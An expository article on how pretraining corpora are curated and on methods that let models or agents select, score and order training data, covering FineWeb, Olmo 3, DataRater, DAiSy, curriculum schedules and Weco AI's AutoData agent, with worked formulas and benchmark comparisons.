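# Prospects for AI models curating their own pretraining data

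## What curating pretraining data involves, and what handing it to a model would mean

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model starts with random parameters and works through a very large body of text, called the corpus, which is split into tokens that are each a word or a piece of one. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most of what a model can later write about chemistry or French grammar comes from this stage.

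No developer trains on all the text available. Developers start with a candidate pool, which is all the text that could go into the corpus, and for most of them the bulk of it comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has published snapshots of public websites since 2007, about a hundred of them by mid-2024. Curation, the whole process of turning the pool into the corpus, has four operations: finding text, scoring it to keep the better part, rewriting it, and ordering it, which includes deciding when and how often each text appears in training. Companies tend to treat their curation methods as trade secrets, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) complain in *The FineWeb Datasets*, so the detailed public accounts come from open projects.

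### One web page, from crawl to training batch

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest of these accounts. It describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with all its training data. Suppose that Common Crawl's crawler once fetched a page explaining the tides. Common Crawl, rather than the Olmo team, would then have found the page. The team took 104 of Common Crawl's snapshots, reaching to the end of 2024, and also ran its own crawler, which collected 238 million PDF documents, mostly from academic sites.

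A program first strips the page of its menus and formatting code. Rules then drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, along with pages that are too short, too long, full of symbols or full of repetition, and a small language classifier drops pages that are not in English. These steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Deduplication then removes exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion documents, and near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion. If three other sites had copied the tides page with a different header, it would keep only the most recently crawled version. A last pass deletes long repeated passages inside documents, which brings the count to 9.7 billion.

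One classifier now assigns the page to one of 24 topics, and another gives it its first quality score. The team trained the second classifier to tell ordinary web text from a set of good examples, which were answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and several collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. This is a narrow measure of quality, by which a clear explanation of the tides should score well but a poem might not. The team then split each topic into 20 bands by score, making 480 buckets, and decided how much to draw from each. In its example, the team drops the worst 40% of a topic and includes the best 5% seven times. The finished corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from 3.15 billion distinct web pages. Those pages are roughly one in eighty of the documents at the start, and removing duplicates accounts for much of the reduction.

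Most of these pages enter the corpus as originally written. Rewriting happens in a second stage, midtraining, for which the team prepared 100 billion tokens of better or more specialised text. Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, rewrote a set of mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens of cleaner exposition. In a short test, training on an equal mix of rewritten pages and web text raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 27.4 points over the starting checkpoint. Midtraining is also the clearest example of ordering, because the team deliberately placed the midtraining data near the end of training and allowed web pages from the top tenth by quality to appear there again.

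During training, the tides page becomes part of a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which goes into a batch of about four million tokens (for the smaller of the two Olmo models). The model's parameters change once in response to the whole batch.

### How developers tell a better corpus from a worse one

Developers cannot tell which of two six-trillion-token corpora is better by reading them. The only direct test is to train a model on each, and the larger Olmo model took about 47 days to pretrain on up to 1,024 processors. Developers therefore train small proxy models in place of the large one. To set its topic proportions, the Olmo team trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, using about five models per category. The team then fitted a regression to predict error from the mixture and chose the mixture with the lowest predicted error, subject to a cap on how often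 any text could repeat.

Small models are useful for predicting which corpus will be better for a large one, but they are far from safe to rely on. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora, with three random seeds, and compared every pair of corpora. The ranking at 150 million parameters picked the corpus that was better at one billion in about 80% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions were more accurate when the corpora differed widely in their effect, so a search among many similar candidates will presumably do worse than 80%.

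Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a more awkward weakness. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At one learning rate (the size of the step by which training changes the parameters) the original won. At a slightly higher rate, which a practitioner might equally well have picked, the other did. Their explanation starts from the change in validation loss after a single training step:

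Δ ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation text, and H the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how much the training data move the model in the direction that lowers the validation loss. The second grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and reverse a ranking. They therefore train proxies at a very small learning rate. Across 23 ways of preparing data, this brought the rank correlation between a small proxy and a separately tuned one-billion-parameter model above 0.95.

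Developers also need something to measure a proxy on. One option is a held-out set, which is text they keep out of training and use to test how well the model predicts unfamiliar text. The usual unit is bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. If a model gives a 20-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, that is 10 bits over 20 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte. Lower is better, and counting bytes allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. However, this measure rewards closeness to whatever text the held-out set contains.

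The other choice is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as MMLU's multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. Benchmarks are closer to what developers care about, but small models often score no better than chance on them. Ettinger and colleagues instead compute bits per byte on the correct answers, because the probability of the correct answer starts to rise well before the model picks it. Magnusson and colleagues report that similar likelihood measures made several common benchmarks more than 80% predictable at one billion parameters, with 0.01% of the compute.

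A benchmark becomes unreliable when its questions appear in the training data, a problem called contamination that can happen without any cheating. The Olmo team searched its midtraining data for overlapping word sequences and found entire validation and test sets inside ready-made public collections. Two matched runs, one with the leaked text and one without, differed substantially on some reading and mathematics benchmarks, although part of the gap may reflect the loss of legitimate practice examples that the team had also deleted. GSM8K had leaked completely, but the model trained without the leaked text scored higher on it. Contamination is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it does not reliably show how wrong the score is. The risk is greater for an automated curator, because a procedure that selects data to raise a benchmark score will tend to favour leaked questions.

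### From rules to agents

The oldest method of selection is the hand-written rule. C4, an early web corpus, dropped lines without closing punctuation and pages that contained a curly bracket. Quality classifiers came next. GPT-3's developers trained one on books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the general method, which needs only a reference set of good text, a pool of mostly poor text and a fraction to keep. Later classifiers learned from a large language model's ratings instead of a reference set. Other methods assess a document by its effect on the model that trains on it, regardless of what the text looks like. *TBDFiltering* (2026) lists several, including influence functions, which estimate how the loss on other examples would change if one training example were given more weight. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar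 and colleagues (2025) fit a scoring model directly to the loss on held-out text. The newest methods use agents that write the curation procedure, such as the one that Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) of the company Weco AI describe in *AutoData*. Older methods are still used alongside newer ones, and the tides page went through a dozen rules before it reached a quality classifier.

Learned selection and agentic curation differ in how much of the procedure a model decides. In learned selection, people write the procedure and leave one part open, a scoring model whose parameters an optimiser fits to a stated objective, such as agreement with a larger model's ratings or lower loss on held-out text. The scoring model gives each document a number, but it cannot change how deduplication works or decide to divide the pool by topic first. In agentic curation, a language-model agent proposes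 the procedure, runs it, reads the result and revises it. The agent produces a program, which can contain any operation that the people running the agent permit.

The difference affects how easily people can check such a system. A learned scorer gives scores without reasons, but the range of things it can do is small. An agent can do far more, though it leaves behind code that a person can read. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* that software already handles many individual operations, such as deduplication and rewriting, while people still mostly decide which technique to use, how to adapt it and when to abandon it. Agentic curation tries to automate those decisions. An agent can also use a learned scorer by calling it from the program it writes.

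The phrase "curating its own data" is loose, because a model at the start of pretraining has random parameters and cannot judge anything. Another system has to do the judging, usually an earlier model and often another company's. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) filtered its data with a scoring model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and Olmo 3 learned some of its mathematics from pages that Qwen3 had rewritten. Some methods come closest to the literal case by scoring documents with measurements taken from the model being trained. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls these target-model signals, though it also includes methods that take the measurements from a smaller proxy or an off-the-shelf model. In practice, then, there are two models to consider, and a preference or blind spot in the curating system can end up in the model being trained.

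### Five decisions

"Autonomous" is too coarse a word for such systems, because a system may be free to make some decisions but not others. Five decisions matter here, and the last column of the table grades FineWeb on each. FineWeb is a 15-trillion-token corpus that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built largely by hand in 2024.

| Decision | What it settles | FineWeb |
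|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | What the corpus should make a model good at, and which score stands for that | People, who chose eight benchmarks |
| Who sets the candidate pool? | Which text is open to selection at all | People, who took 96 Common Crawl snapshots |
| Who designs the procedure? | The filters, their thresholds and the order of the steps | People, guided by test runs |
| Who carries it out? | The treatment of each document | Conventional software and a small language classifier |
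| Who accepts the result? | Whether a model trains on the corpus, or the work goes back | People, who compared test models and read samples |

Most of the labour falls under the third row. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 test models because they could settle almost none of the design questions by argument. To find new filters, they computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, drew up 16 candidate rules from the statistics that differed, and kept three. They had also assumed that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots would help, but it barely did. So they took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of it that had survived deduplication and another on text from the nine tenths that had been removed. The removed text proved better, so they switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately. A system that took over the third decision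 would also have to notice when a standard step works less well than expected and devise an experiment to find out why.

FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus from the same team, changes one row of the table. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small model fitted to those ratings scored the rest. People still wrote the prompt, which asked for school-level knowledge, and set the cut-off at 3, but a model judged which pages met the description. Its judgements shifted the corpus towards history and teaching and away from entertainment, business and travel. MMLU scores rose from 33% to 37%.

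Meng and colleagues' agent makes the third and fourth decisions, while people set the pool, the selection size, the proxy and the metric. Kang and colleagues divide the work in much the same way, though their main experiments concern tuning image-and-text models after pretraining. Their agents may write any selection policy but may not change the evaluation code or the contamination check.

Acceptance is the hardest of the five to grade because a search loop automates part of it without anyone deciding that it should. If a program tries two hundred candidates and keeps the one with the best score, it has rejected the other 199 automatically, and the person who approves the winner may never look at the text behind it. The FineWeb team, by contrast, read pages from both the kept and the removed data when deduplication had the opposite of the expected effect, and found that the kept data held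 more advertisements and lists of keywords.

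## Scoring documents by what they teach, and deciding when to show them

DataRater, which Google DeepMind published in May 2025, scores a page by its effect on a model trained on it, rather than by its resemblance to good text. Calian and colleagues want developers to specify only the result and let an optimiser find the documents that produce it.

### How DataRater learns a score

The problem has two levels, one inside the other, and the usual name for it is bilevel optimisation. At the inner level, an ordinary language model with parameters θ trains on weighted documents. At the outer level, an optimiser adjusts a second, smaller network, the rater, whose parameters are η. It looks for the rater whose weights leave the inner model with the lowest loss L on held-out text:

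η* = argmin_η E[ L(θ_T(η); D_held-out) ]

Here θ_T(η) is the inner model after T training steps on documents weighted by that rater, and E averages over the randomness of training.

Each inner step starts with a batch of documents. The rater reads each document xᵢ and gives it a score φ(xᵢ), and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(φ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(xⱼ))

If a batch has three documents with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The inner model then takes a normal training step, except that the first document's gradient counts for about seven times as much as the third's. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. The aim is to decide whether to keep or drop each document, but finding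 the best subset directly is computationally intractable, so the method uses smooth weights instead.

The rater learns from what happens next. After two inner steps, the algorithm measures the inner model's loss on a held-out batch and passes the gradient of that loss back through both steps to the rater's scores. This is the meta-gradient, and it gives the change in held-out loss that would have followed from slightly different scores. For one step of plain gradient descent with step size α, the chain rule gives a short expression:

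∂L/∂φᵢ = −α wᵢ (aᵢ − ā)

Here aᵢ is the usefulness of document i, measured as the dot product of its gradient with the held-out gradient, and ā is the weighted average of these values over the batch. Suppose the three documents have values of 1, 3 and 0. The weighted average is 1.40, so the second document's score rises and the other two scores fall. The first document's score falls even though the document helped, because it helped less than average.

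The actual system uses the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent, and differentiating through a training step requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Calian and colleagues tried passing the gradient through one, two, four and eight inner steps and found that two worked about as well as more. They also averaged the signal over eight inner models and restarted these periodically, so that the rater learned from models at different stages of training.

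Once the rater is trained, the system stops weighting sequences and uses top-K filtering instead. To discard 75% of the text and still fill a batch of 256 sequences, it draws 1,024, scores them and trains on the top 256. It can also use the overall distribution of scores to estimate the probability that a document would be selected this way, which lets many machines filter a corpus in parallel before training begins.

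### What the rater saved and what it cost

The rater had 50 million parameters, and each of the eight inner models had 400 million. Calian and colleagues trained a separate rater for each of three corpora, then trained new models of 50 million to one billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of each. The corpora were the Pile, which was the least filtered, C4, which is cleaned with hand-written rules, and a version of C4 without most of that cleaning. In tests with the smallest model, the best discard rate was 75% for the Pile, 50% for the less-cleaned C4 and 10% for C4. These rates remained the best up to one billion parameters, but it is unclear whether they would hold for much larger models.

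In the best case, a one-billion-parameter model matched its unfiltered baseline with 46.6% less compute, even after counting the compute used to run the rater over the candidates. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons across corpora, model sizes and measures. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the sensible continuation of a short passage, filtering raised the score of the largest model trained on the Pile from 41.5% to 46.2%. The largest model trained on C4 improved only from 50.3% to 50.8%, and its loss on Wikipedia got very slightly worse.

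Training the rater cost 58.4% as much compute as training a single one-billion-parameter model. If that model's training run costs 1, and filtering saves 0.466 per run, the totals in the best case are:

| Runs | Without a rater | With a rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.584 + 0.534 = 1.118 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.584 + 1.068 = 1.652 |

The rater therefore takes until the second run to save as much compute as its training used. It could do so within the first run if that run were larger and the saving carried over. On a corpus like C4, where some measures never reached the baseline, it might never do so.

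### The held-out set decides what counts as valuable

People still chose the text used to measure the rater's success. In the main experiments, this held-out set came from the same distribution as the training data, so a document was valuable if it helped a model predict more of the same corpus. This is a sensible general-purpose choice. The rater for the Pile gave low scores to garbled encodings, scanning errors, tables of numbers and private security keys, which few people would miss. But it also gave low scores to text in other languages, because the Pile is more than 97% English and training on French does little to reduce a model's loss on it.

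Hand-written rules outperformed the rater in the results published by Calian and colleagues, who do not dwell on the comparison. On unfiltered C4, the rater raised the largest model's HellaSwag score from 35.0% to 36.9%. A model of the same size trained on ordinary C4, which is filtered by hand-written rules, scored 50.3% without the rater. It also scored higher on the other four question-answering tests. The optimiser probably worked as intended, since the rater's target was unfiltered web text and it did reduce the loss on that. The people who wrote C4's rules had a different idea of good text, which happened to suit the benchmarks better.

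The choice of held-out set affects which documents are selected. In a fine-tuning experiment, Calian and colleagues used human-curated conversations as the held-out set, and the rater strongly favoured forums, Quora and podcasts. They warn that a held-out set that underrepresents some groups could teach the rater to devalue text about them, and they recommend auditing the objective as well as the resulting corpus.

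### Successors to DataRater

The most direct successor, *SkillRater* (2026), splits the single score into several. Sahi, Dohmann and colleagues at the company Perceptron argue that one score cannot serve a model that has to learn several unrelated skills. They trained one rater for general visual understanding, one for reading text in images and one for science and mathematics, each against its own set of benchmarks. A training example stays if any rater ranks it highly enough. They tested this in midtraining on a two-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and evaluated the model on benchmarks that no rater had used.

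The average score was 44.7% without filtering, 45.9% with a single DataRater-style scorer and 48.4% with three raters. The three raters' scores were almost uncorrelated, which supports the idea that they measure different things. But a single rater as large as the three combined reached 47.0% when it trained on all the pooled target benchmarks. By that comparison, a better choice of target contributed about as much to the gain as the division into skills.

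A rater that works on one corpus may also fail on the next. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, note that DataRater needed a new rater for each corpus and that nobody had shown such a rater transferring to an unfamiliar dataset. They trace the problem to competition between documents. A document gains weight only if it beats the weighted average. As the best documents gain weight, that average rises, until most weights fall towards zero and the rater can no longer tell good text from bad. The competition also rewards features that are easy to detect, even if they are only shortcuts. Their proof covers a related objective with the language models held fixed, so it applies to DataRater only by analogy.

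Du and colleagues address this by turning the problem into ordinary regression. They train one language model on the candidate data and another on the candidate data plus the target data. A document's value is the difference between the two models' losses on it. The scorer then learns to predict that value, without documents competing against each other. The scorer transferred to new datasets and from smaller to larger models, but the tests were on safety data and instruction tuning, and pretraining corpora are far larger and more varied.

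None of these experiments approaches the scale of a frontier model. The largest text model that Calian and colleagues trained in their pretraining experiments had one billion parameters, and they describe scaling the meta-gradient to very large models as an open question. They thank Google's Gemini Data Team for feedback but do not claim that Google uses DataRater to train Gemini.

### Scores that change during training

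A document's training value probably changes as the model learns, since a page of simple arithmetic has little to teach a model that can already do algebra. A fixed score can't reflect that change. When Calian and colleagues gave their rater information about the inner model's current state, they found that it favored different sources as training went on.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Data Selection for Efficient LLM Pretraining*, had already built a system on this idea. Its "agents" are three scoring methods, for quality, source and topic, rather than language models that plan or write code. A formula combines their scores. During training, the system estimates how much sampled documents help the current model on reference tasks, and adjusts the scoring weights accordingly. Bai and colleagues were responding to a conflict between the methods. For example,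 arXiv papers that a quality classifier rated between 4 and 5 out of 5 had very little measured influence on a 1.3-billion-parameter model at training step 1,500.

The main obstacle to updating scores is the computing time required. *OPUS* (2026) scores candidates at every training step by comparing the update each would cause with the direction that would help on a reference set. This requires running every candidate through the model, including many that the system then discards. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) compared such methods at equal computing time. Random sampling finished a run with a 124-million-parameter model in 28.8 GPU-hours, at a loss of 3.52 on benchmark answers. In the same time, OPUS and MATES, an older method that periodically retrains a separate scoring model, selected better text but trained on less of it, and reached higher losses of 3.63 and 3.57, respectively.

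DAiSy avoids most of this computation by measuring only the documents that the model trains on anyway. The normal training step already computes each document's gradient, and DAiSy compares it with the gradient on a target set. A linear model then learns to predict the result of this comparison from a numerical summary of the document that another network computed once in advance. Scoring a new candidate takes one dot product. Fan and Jaggi put the overhead at about 5.6% of the arithmetic, although their measured running times were 13% to 51% longer than with random sampling, depending on how many candidates the system considered.

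When the target was questions and answers from five benchmarks' training sets, DAiSy reached the random baseline's final loss on held-out benchmark text with 7.6 times fewer tokens at 124 million parameters and 4.7 times fewer at 720 million. This comparison favored DAiSy because it was choosing text to resemble the test. A fairer trial used 721 highly rated educational web pages as the target and compared the result with training on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered by an ordinary classifier. At 720 million parameters, DAiSy averaged 53.1% over eight benchmarks with its most selective setting, compared with 52.2% for FineWeb-Edu. With the least selective setting in that trial, DAiSy scored slightly lower than FineWeb-Edu.

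In the same work, Fan and Jaggi used a varied sample of FineWeb as the target for selecting from FineWeb, and gained nothing over random sampling. This fits with DataRater's small effect on C4. A learned scorer can add little when the pool is already fairly clean and the target resembles it.

A changing score can also fail in ways a developer would not predict from the target. Fan and Jaggi ran a test with target benchmarks split evenly among six languages, while half of the available text was Chinese. At one setting the system chose about 80% Chinese text, and predictions in the other five languages got much worse. In another test they limited the pool to ten billion tokens, so documents had to repeat. A scorer that relied heavily on its past measurements kept choosing the same small part of the pool until the model overfitted. It did better when old measurements lost weight faster.

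### Ordering text by difficulty or quality

Curriculum learning is a simpler approach that sorts the text before training and then keeps that order. Its classic form runs from easy to hard, and its record in pretraining is mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling*, by Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, covers over 200 models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, using six measures of difficulty. It found that a curriculum worked well as a warm-up, with random order afterwards.

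Other results suggest that the benefit is mostly limited to small models or small corpora. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three linguistic curricula on the Pythia family of models. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases. The curricula made training more stable in the smaller models, but the differences were smaller in larger models. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered text by its measured influence on training and beat random order by up to 4.6 percentage points on Llama-style models, and by more on an older architecture. However, those experiments used deliberately small corpora, where each document matters more than it would among trillions of tokens.

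Sorting from low quality to high has a stronger rationale, because models tend to forget what they saw early on. But it used to produce disappointing results, and *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason. Developers normally shrink the learning rate towards the end of training so that the model settles. In the paper's standard set-up, it fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, which makes the last updates about 300 times smaller for a gradient of the same size. A curriculum that saves the best documents for the end therefore shows them when the model can learn least from them.

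Luo and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, ascending quality clearly beat random order, but the advantage shrank as they made the learning-rate decay longer or deeper. They recovered much of it by stopping the decay at about a third of the peak rate and by averaging the last few saved versions of the model, which smooths out noise without shrinking the updates. With sorted data, these changes raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order with normal decay. They also tested "folding", an earlier proposal that sorts the text several times over in successive stages, but did not find its reported benefit at their scale. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a low-budget training run that used both the sorted order and the averaging.

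### When to bring in the best text

Midtraining, in which developers switch to a richer data mixture late in training, is a coarse version of the same idea. It is already in use, although the theory is less advanced. Luo and colleagues list OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash among the models trained this way. People usually decide when to switch, but the best time depends on settings that a data team may not control.

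*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested the switch in over 250 runs. In the main experiments, the models first trained on general web text and then received a fixed budget of mathematical text, either all at the end or starting earlier in a mixture with more web text. With a constant learning rate, keeping all the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss on mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this later phase, the same documents gave a lower loss if they were mixed in earlier. The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics.

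*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that gives similar reason for caution. Adding more curated text in the final 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until then. Under the common cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually from early on, the same addition produced a slightly lower score than an unchanged mixture.

Developers can partly measure where in training the best text should go. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes a test in which a finished model goes back over its own training batches in their original order. When the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of training, the model best predicted batches from slightly before the end, which suggests that the very last text had less effect on it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) followed this up with 610-million-parameter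 models and found that high-quality text helped most when it was placed at the point in training where the finished model predicted the batches best.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, offer a theory that accounts for some of the mixed results. In a simplified model of training, they treat poor text as text with more random error in it, and find that the final excess error behaves like

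t⁻ˢ + η ∫₀ᵗ K(t−τ) σ²(τ)/b(τ) dτ

In this formula, η is the learning rate. The first term shrinks as the model trains for longer, at a rate that depends on the task's difficulty, s. The second adds up the noise from every earlier moment τ, where σ² is the noise in the text and b is the batch size. The function K gets smaller with time, so recent noise counts most. With a constant batch size, the cleanest text should go at the end. But if the batch size grows in a particular way during training, the larger batches average out the late noise, and it no longer matters where the clean text goes. So if an experiment finds that ordering has no effect, the reason may be the rest of the training recipe more than the quality of the scores.

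Zhu and colleagues therefore advise cutting the batch size when the good text arrives, keeping it low so that the model takes more steps on that text, and raising it again at the end. They tried this in midtraining on a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active at a time, using 108 billion tokens of proprietary text. The average benchmark score was 1.70 points higher than with a standard schedule. The experiment was much larger than the others on timing, but it tested only how to train on good text once it arrives. It did not compare different orders of documents or use a learned scorer to decide when to switch.

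## Letting an agent write the selection rule

In the methods described so far, people designed the procedure and an optimiser or a formula supplied the scores. AutoData, which Meng and colleagues at Weco AI and the University of Amsterdam published in September 2026, has a language-model agent write the procedure. The agent's rules beat several established selection methods, but their lead over picking documents at random from the same pool was tiny and disappeared at the largest size tested.

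### The test bed and the pool

The search ran in nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source kit for training language models. A single setting, the number of layers, determines the model's width, learning rate and length of training, so it is easy to repeat an experiment at several sizes. Users compete to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, in the shortest time. Performance is measured by CORE, an average of accuracy on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores zero and GPT-2 scores 0.2565. According to nanochat's documentation, reaching GPT-2's score takes about two hours on eight NVIDIA H100 processors and costs roughly $48.

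One of the largest gains came in March 2026, when Karpathy replaced FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus from NVIDIA, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, every other corpus he had tried before then made results worse. A run of this size needs only about 2% of ClimbMix, and nanochat uses the first 2%. Meng and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could choose a better 2%.

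ClimbMix is a hard pool to improve on because even a random sample of it is text that classifiers and an automated search have already improved. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA made it. The researchers started from two corpora that other teams had already filtered and turned each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They grouped the documents by similarity into about 1,000 clusters, dropped the clusters that quality classifiers rated poorly and merged the rest into about 20. To find the best proportions of these clusters, they trained proxy models on sample mixtures, fitted a predictor to the results and used it to decide which mixtures to try next. In the main experiments, the target was performance on three common benchmarks.

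### How the search works

Let D be the pool of N documents, xᵢ the features of document i, and B the number of documents to keep. A selection rule is a function f that takes all of these and returns a subset of B documents. The best rule is

f* = argmax_{f ∈ F} J( A_θ( f(D, {xᵢ}, B) ) )

Here A_θ trains a model on the subset with fixed settings θ, and J scores the trained model (for bits per byte, a lower figure counts as a higher score). F is the set of programs the agent could write. DataRater can adjust its scoring network by following a gradient, but the agent has no gradient from one program to the next, so it has to run each candidate and measure the result. In this search N was about 553 million and B about 14.4 million, or 2.6% of the pool.

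The agent's programs work with eight features of each document:

- **Wording:** the document's length, and how varied its wording is. The measure of variety is the share of distinct n-grams (runs of n tokens), which falls when a page repeats itself.
- **Predictability:** the perplexity of the text under Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well.
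- **Category:** one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as news article or advertisement.
- **Content:** counts of factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps, which Gemini 3 Flash supplied for part of the pool only.

At each step the agent receives a summary of earlier rules and their scores, and writes a new rule as a Python function that selects 14.4 million documents. Training on all of them would take too long, so the system draws 880,000 at random and trains a proxy with 125 million parameters on about 0.42 billion tokens. It does this four times with different random seeds and returns the score to the agent. The score is either CORE or bits per byte on a part of ClimbMix that Meng and colleagues had set aside, depending on the search.

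Developers have built similar agents for the instruction data used after pretraining. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) describes one that examines the data with its own queries and scripts before it writes any filters. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a system that searches over programs for filtering, mixing and deduplicating a fixed pool of data. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, so each trial takes less compute.

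A search takes 200 steps, each with four proxy runs of about ten minutes on one H100:

200 × 4 × 10 minutes = 8,000 minutes ≈ 133 GPU-hours

A 200-step search costs about $400 at the $3 per GPU-hour that nanochat's documentation assumes, roughly as much as eight full nanochat runs. It takes 33 hours on four GPUs in parallel. That is longer than the "overnight" search Meng and colleagues describe, although the rule with the best bits-per-byte score appeared at step 93, after about 15 hours. They ran six searches, one for each combination of three agents and two scores, for a total of about 800 GPU-hours.

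These figures exclude the compute needed to run the agents and calculate the features. Measuring perplexity across the whole pool with a half-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly eight times as many as nanochat's January 2026 run. A developer would need to do this only once per pool, but for a single small model it would use far more compute than the selection could save.

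### The winning rule, line by line

GPT-5.5 wrote the rule with the best bits per byte. The rule first reserves a third of the budget, about 4.8 million documents, for a random "backbone" that it never scores. For the remaining 9.6 million places it draws three random candidates each, or 28.7 million documents, and gives each candidate four partial scores:

s_div = ½ [ tanh z(average n-gram variety) + tanh z(5-gram variety) ]

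s_ppl = tanh z(−log perplexity)

s_len = −| tanh z(log length) |

s_rat = −| tanh z(characters per token) |

The function z measures how far a value lies from the typical one, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so that no extreme value can dominate. The first score rises with varied wording and the second with predictable text. The other two are highest, at zero, for a document of typical length and density, and fall for outliers in either direction. The next line combines them:

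s = s_div + s_ppl × (s_div + 1)/2 + s_len + s_rat

The fraction in the middle acts as a gate on perplexity. Text can be easy to predict because it is well written or because it repeats itself, and perplexity alone cannot separate the two. Suppose a clear article scores 0.6 for variety and 0.5 for predictability. Its gate is 0.8, so predictability adds 0.40 and the total is 1.00 if length and density are typical. A page of repeated boilerplate might score −0.8 for variety and 0.9 for predictability. Its gate is only 0.1, so predictability adds 0.09 and the total is −0.71.

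The rule then adjusts for the kind of document. It groups the candidates into cells by topic and format, and subtracts part of the cell's average score μ from each document's score:

s ← s − ½ λμ, where λ = n / (n + ñ)

Here n is the number of candidates in the cell and ñ is the median number across cells. If a cell has three times the median number of candidates and an average score of −0.4, λ is 0.75 and every document in the cell gains 0.15. Without this step, the rule would favour whole categories that happen to score well, such as long news articles. λ makes the correction weaker in small cells, where a few odd documents can distort the average.

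Finally, the rule divides the candidates into groups of three, adds random noise to each score and keeps the highest scorer in each group. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each document's chance of being kept equals the softmax of the scores in its group, the same formula that DataRater uses for its weights. If the article and the boilerplate page are grouped with a third document that scores 0.2, the article has a 61% chance, the boilerplate 11% and the third document 28%. A random draw would give the boilerplate a 33% chance, so the rule makes boilerplate less common but does not remove it.

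### How much better than random?

The table compares the best rule from each kind of search with random sampling from ClimbMix, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Model size | Random | Rule searched on bits per byte | Rule searched on CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.9484 | **0.9475** | 0.9529 |
| 286M | 0.8477 | **0.8473** | 0.8474 |
| 537M | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | **0.7791** |
| 897M | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | **0.7334** |
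| 1.3B | **0.7055** | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The agent's rule improved on random sampling by 0.0009, or about 0.1%, at 125 million parameters, the model size used in the search. Moving to the next model size in the table improves the figure by more than a hundred times that amount. At 1.3 billion parameters, neither rule was better than random sampling.

Meng and colleagues' claim that AutoData gives the best bits per byte from 125 million to 897 million parameters holds only if one takes the better of its two rules at each size. The rule searched on bits per byte fell slightly behind random sampling at 897 million. The rule searched on CORE won at 537 million and 897 million, but it was clearly worse than random at 125 million. A developer who judged both rules by the smallest model's bits per byte would have discarded the one that did better at larger sizes.

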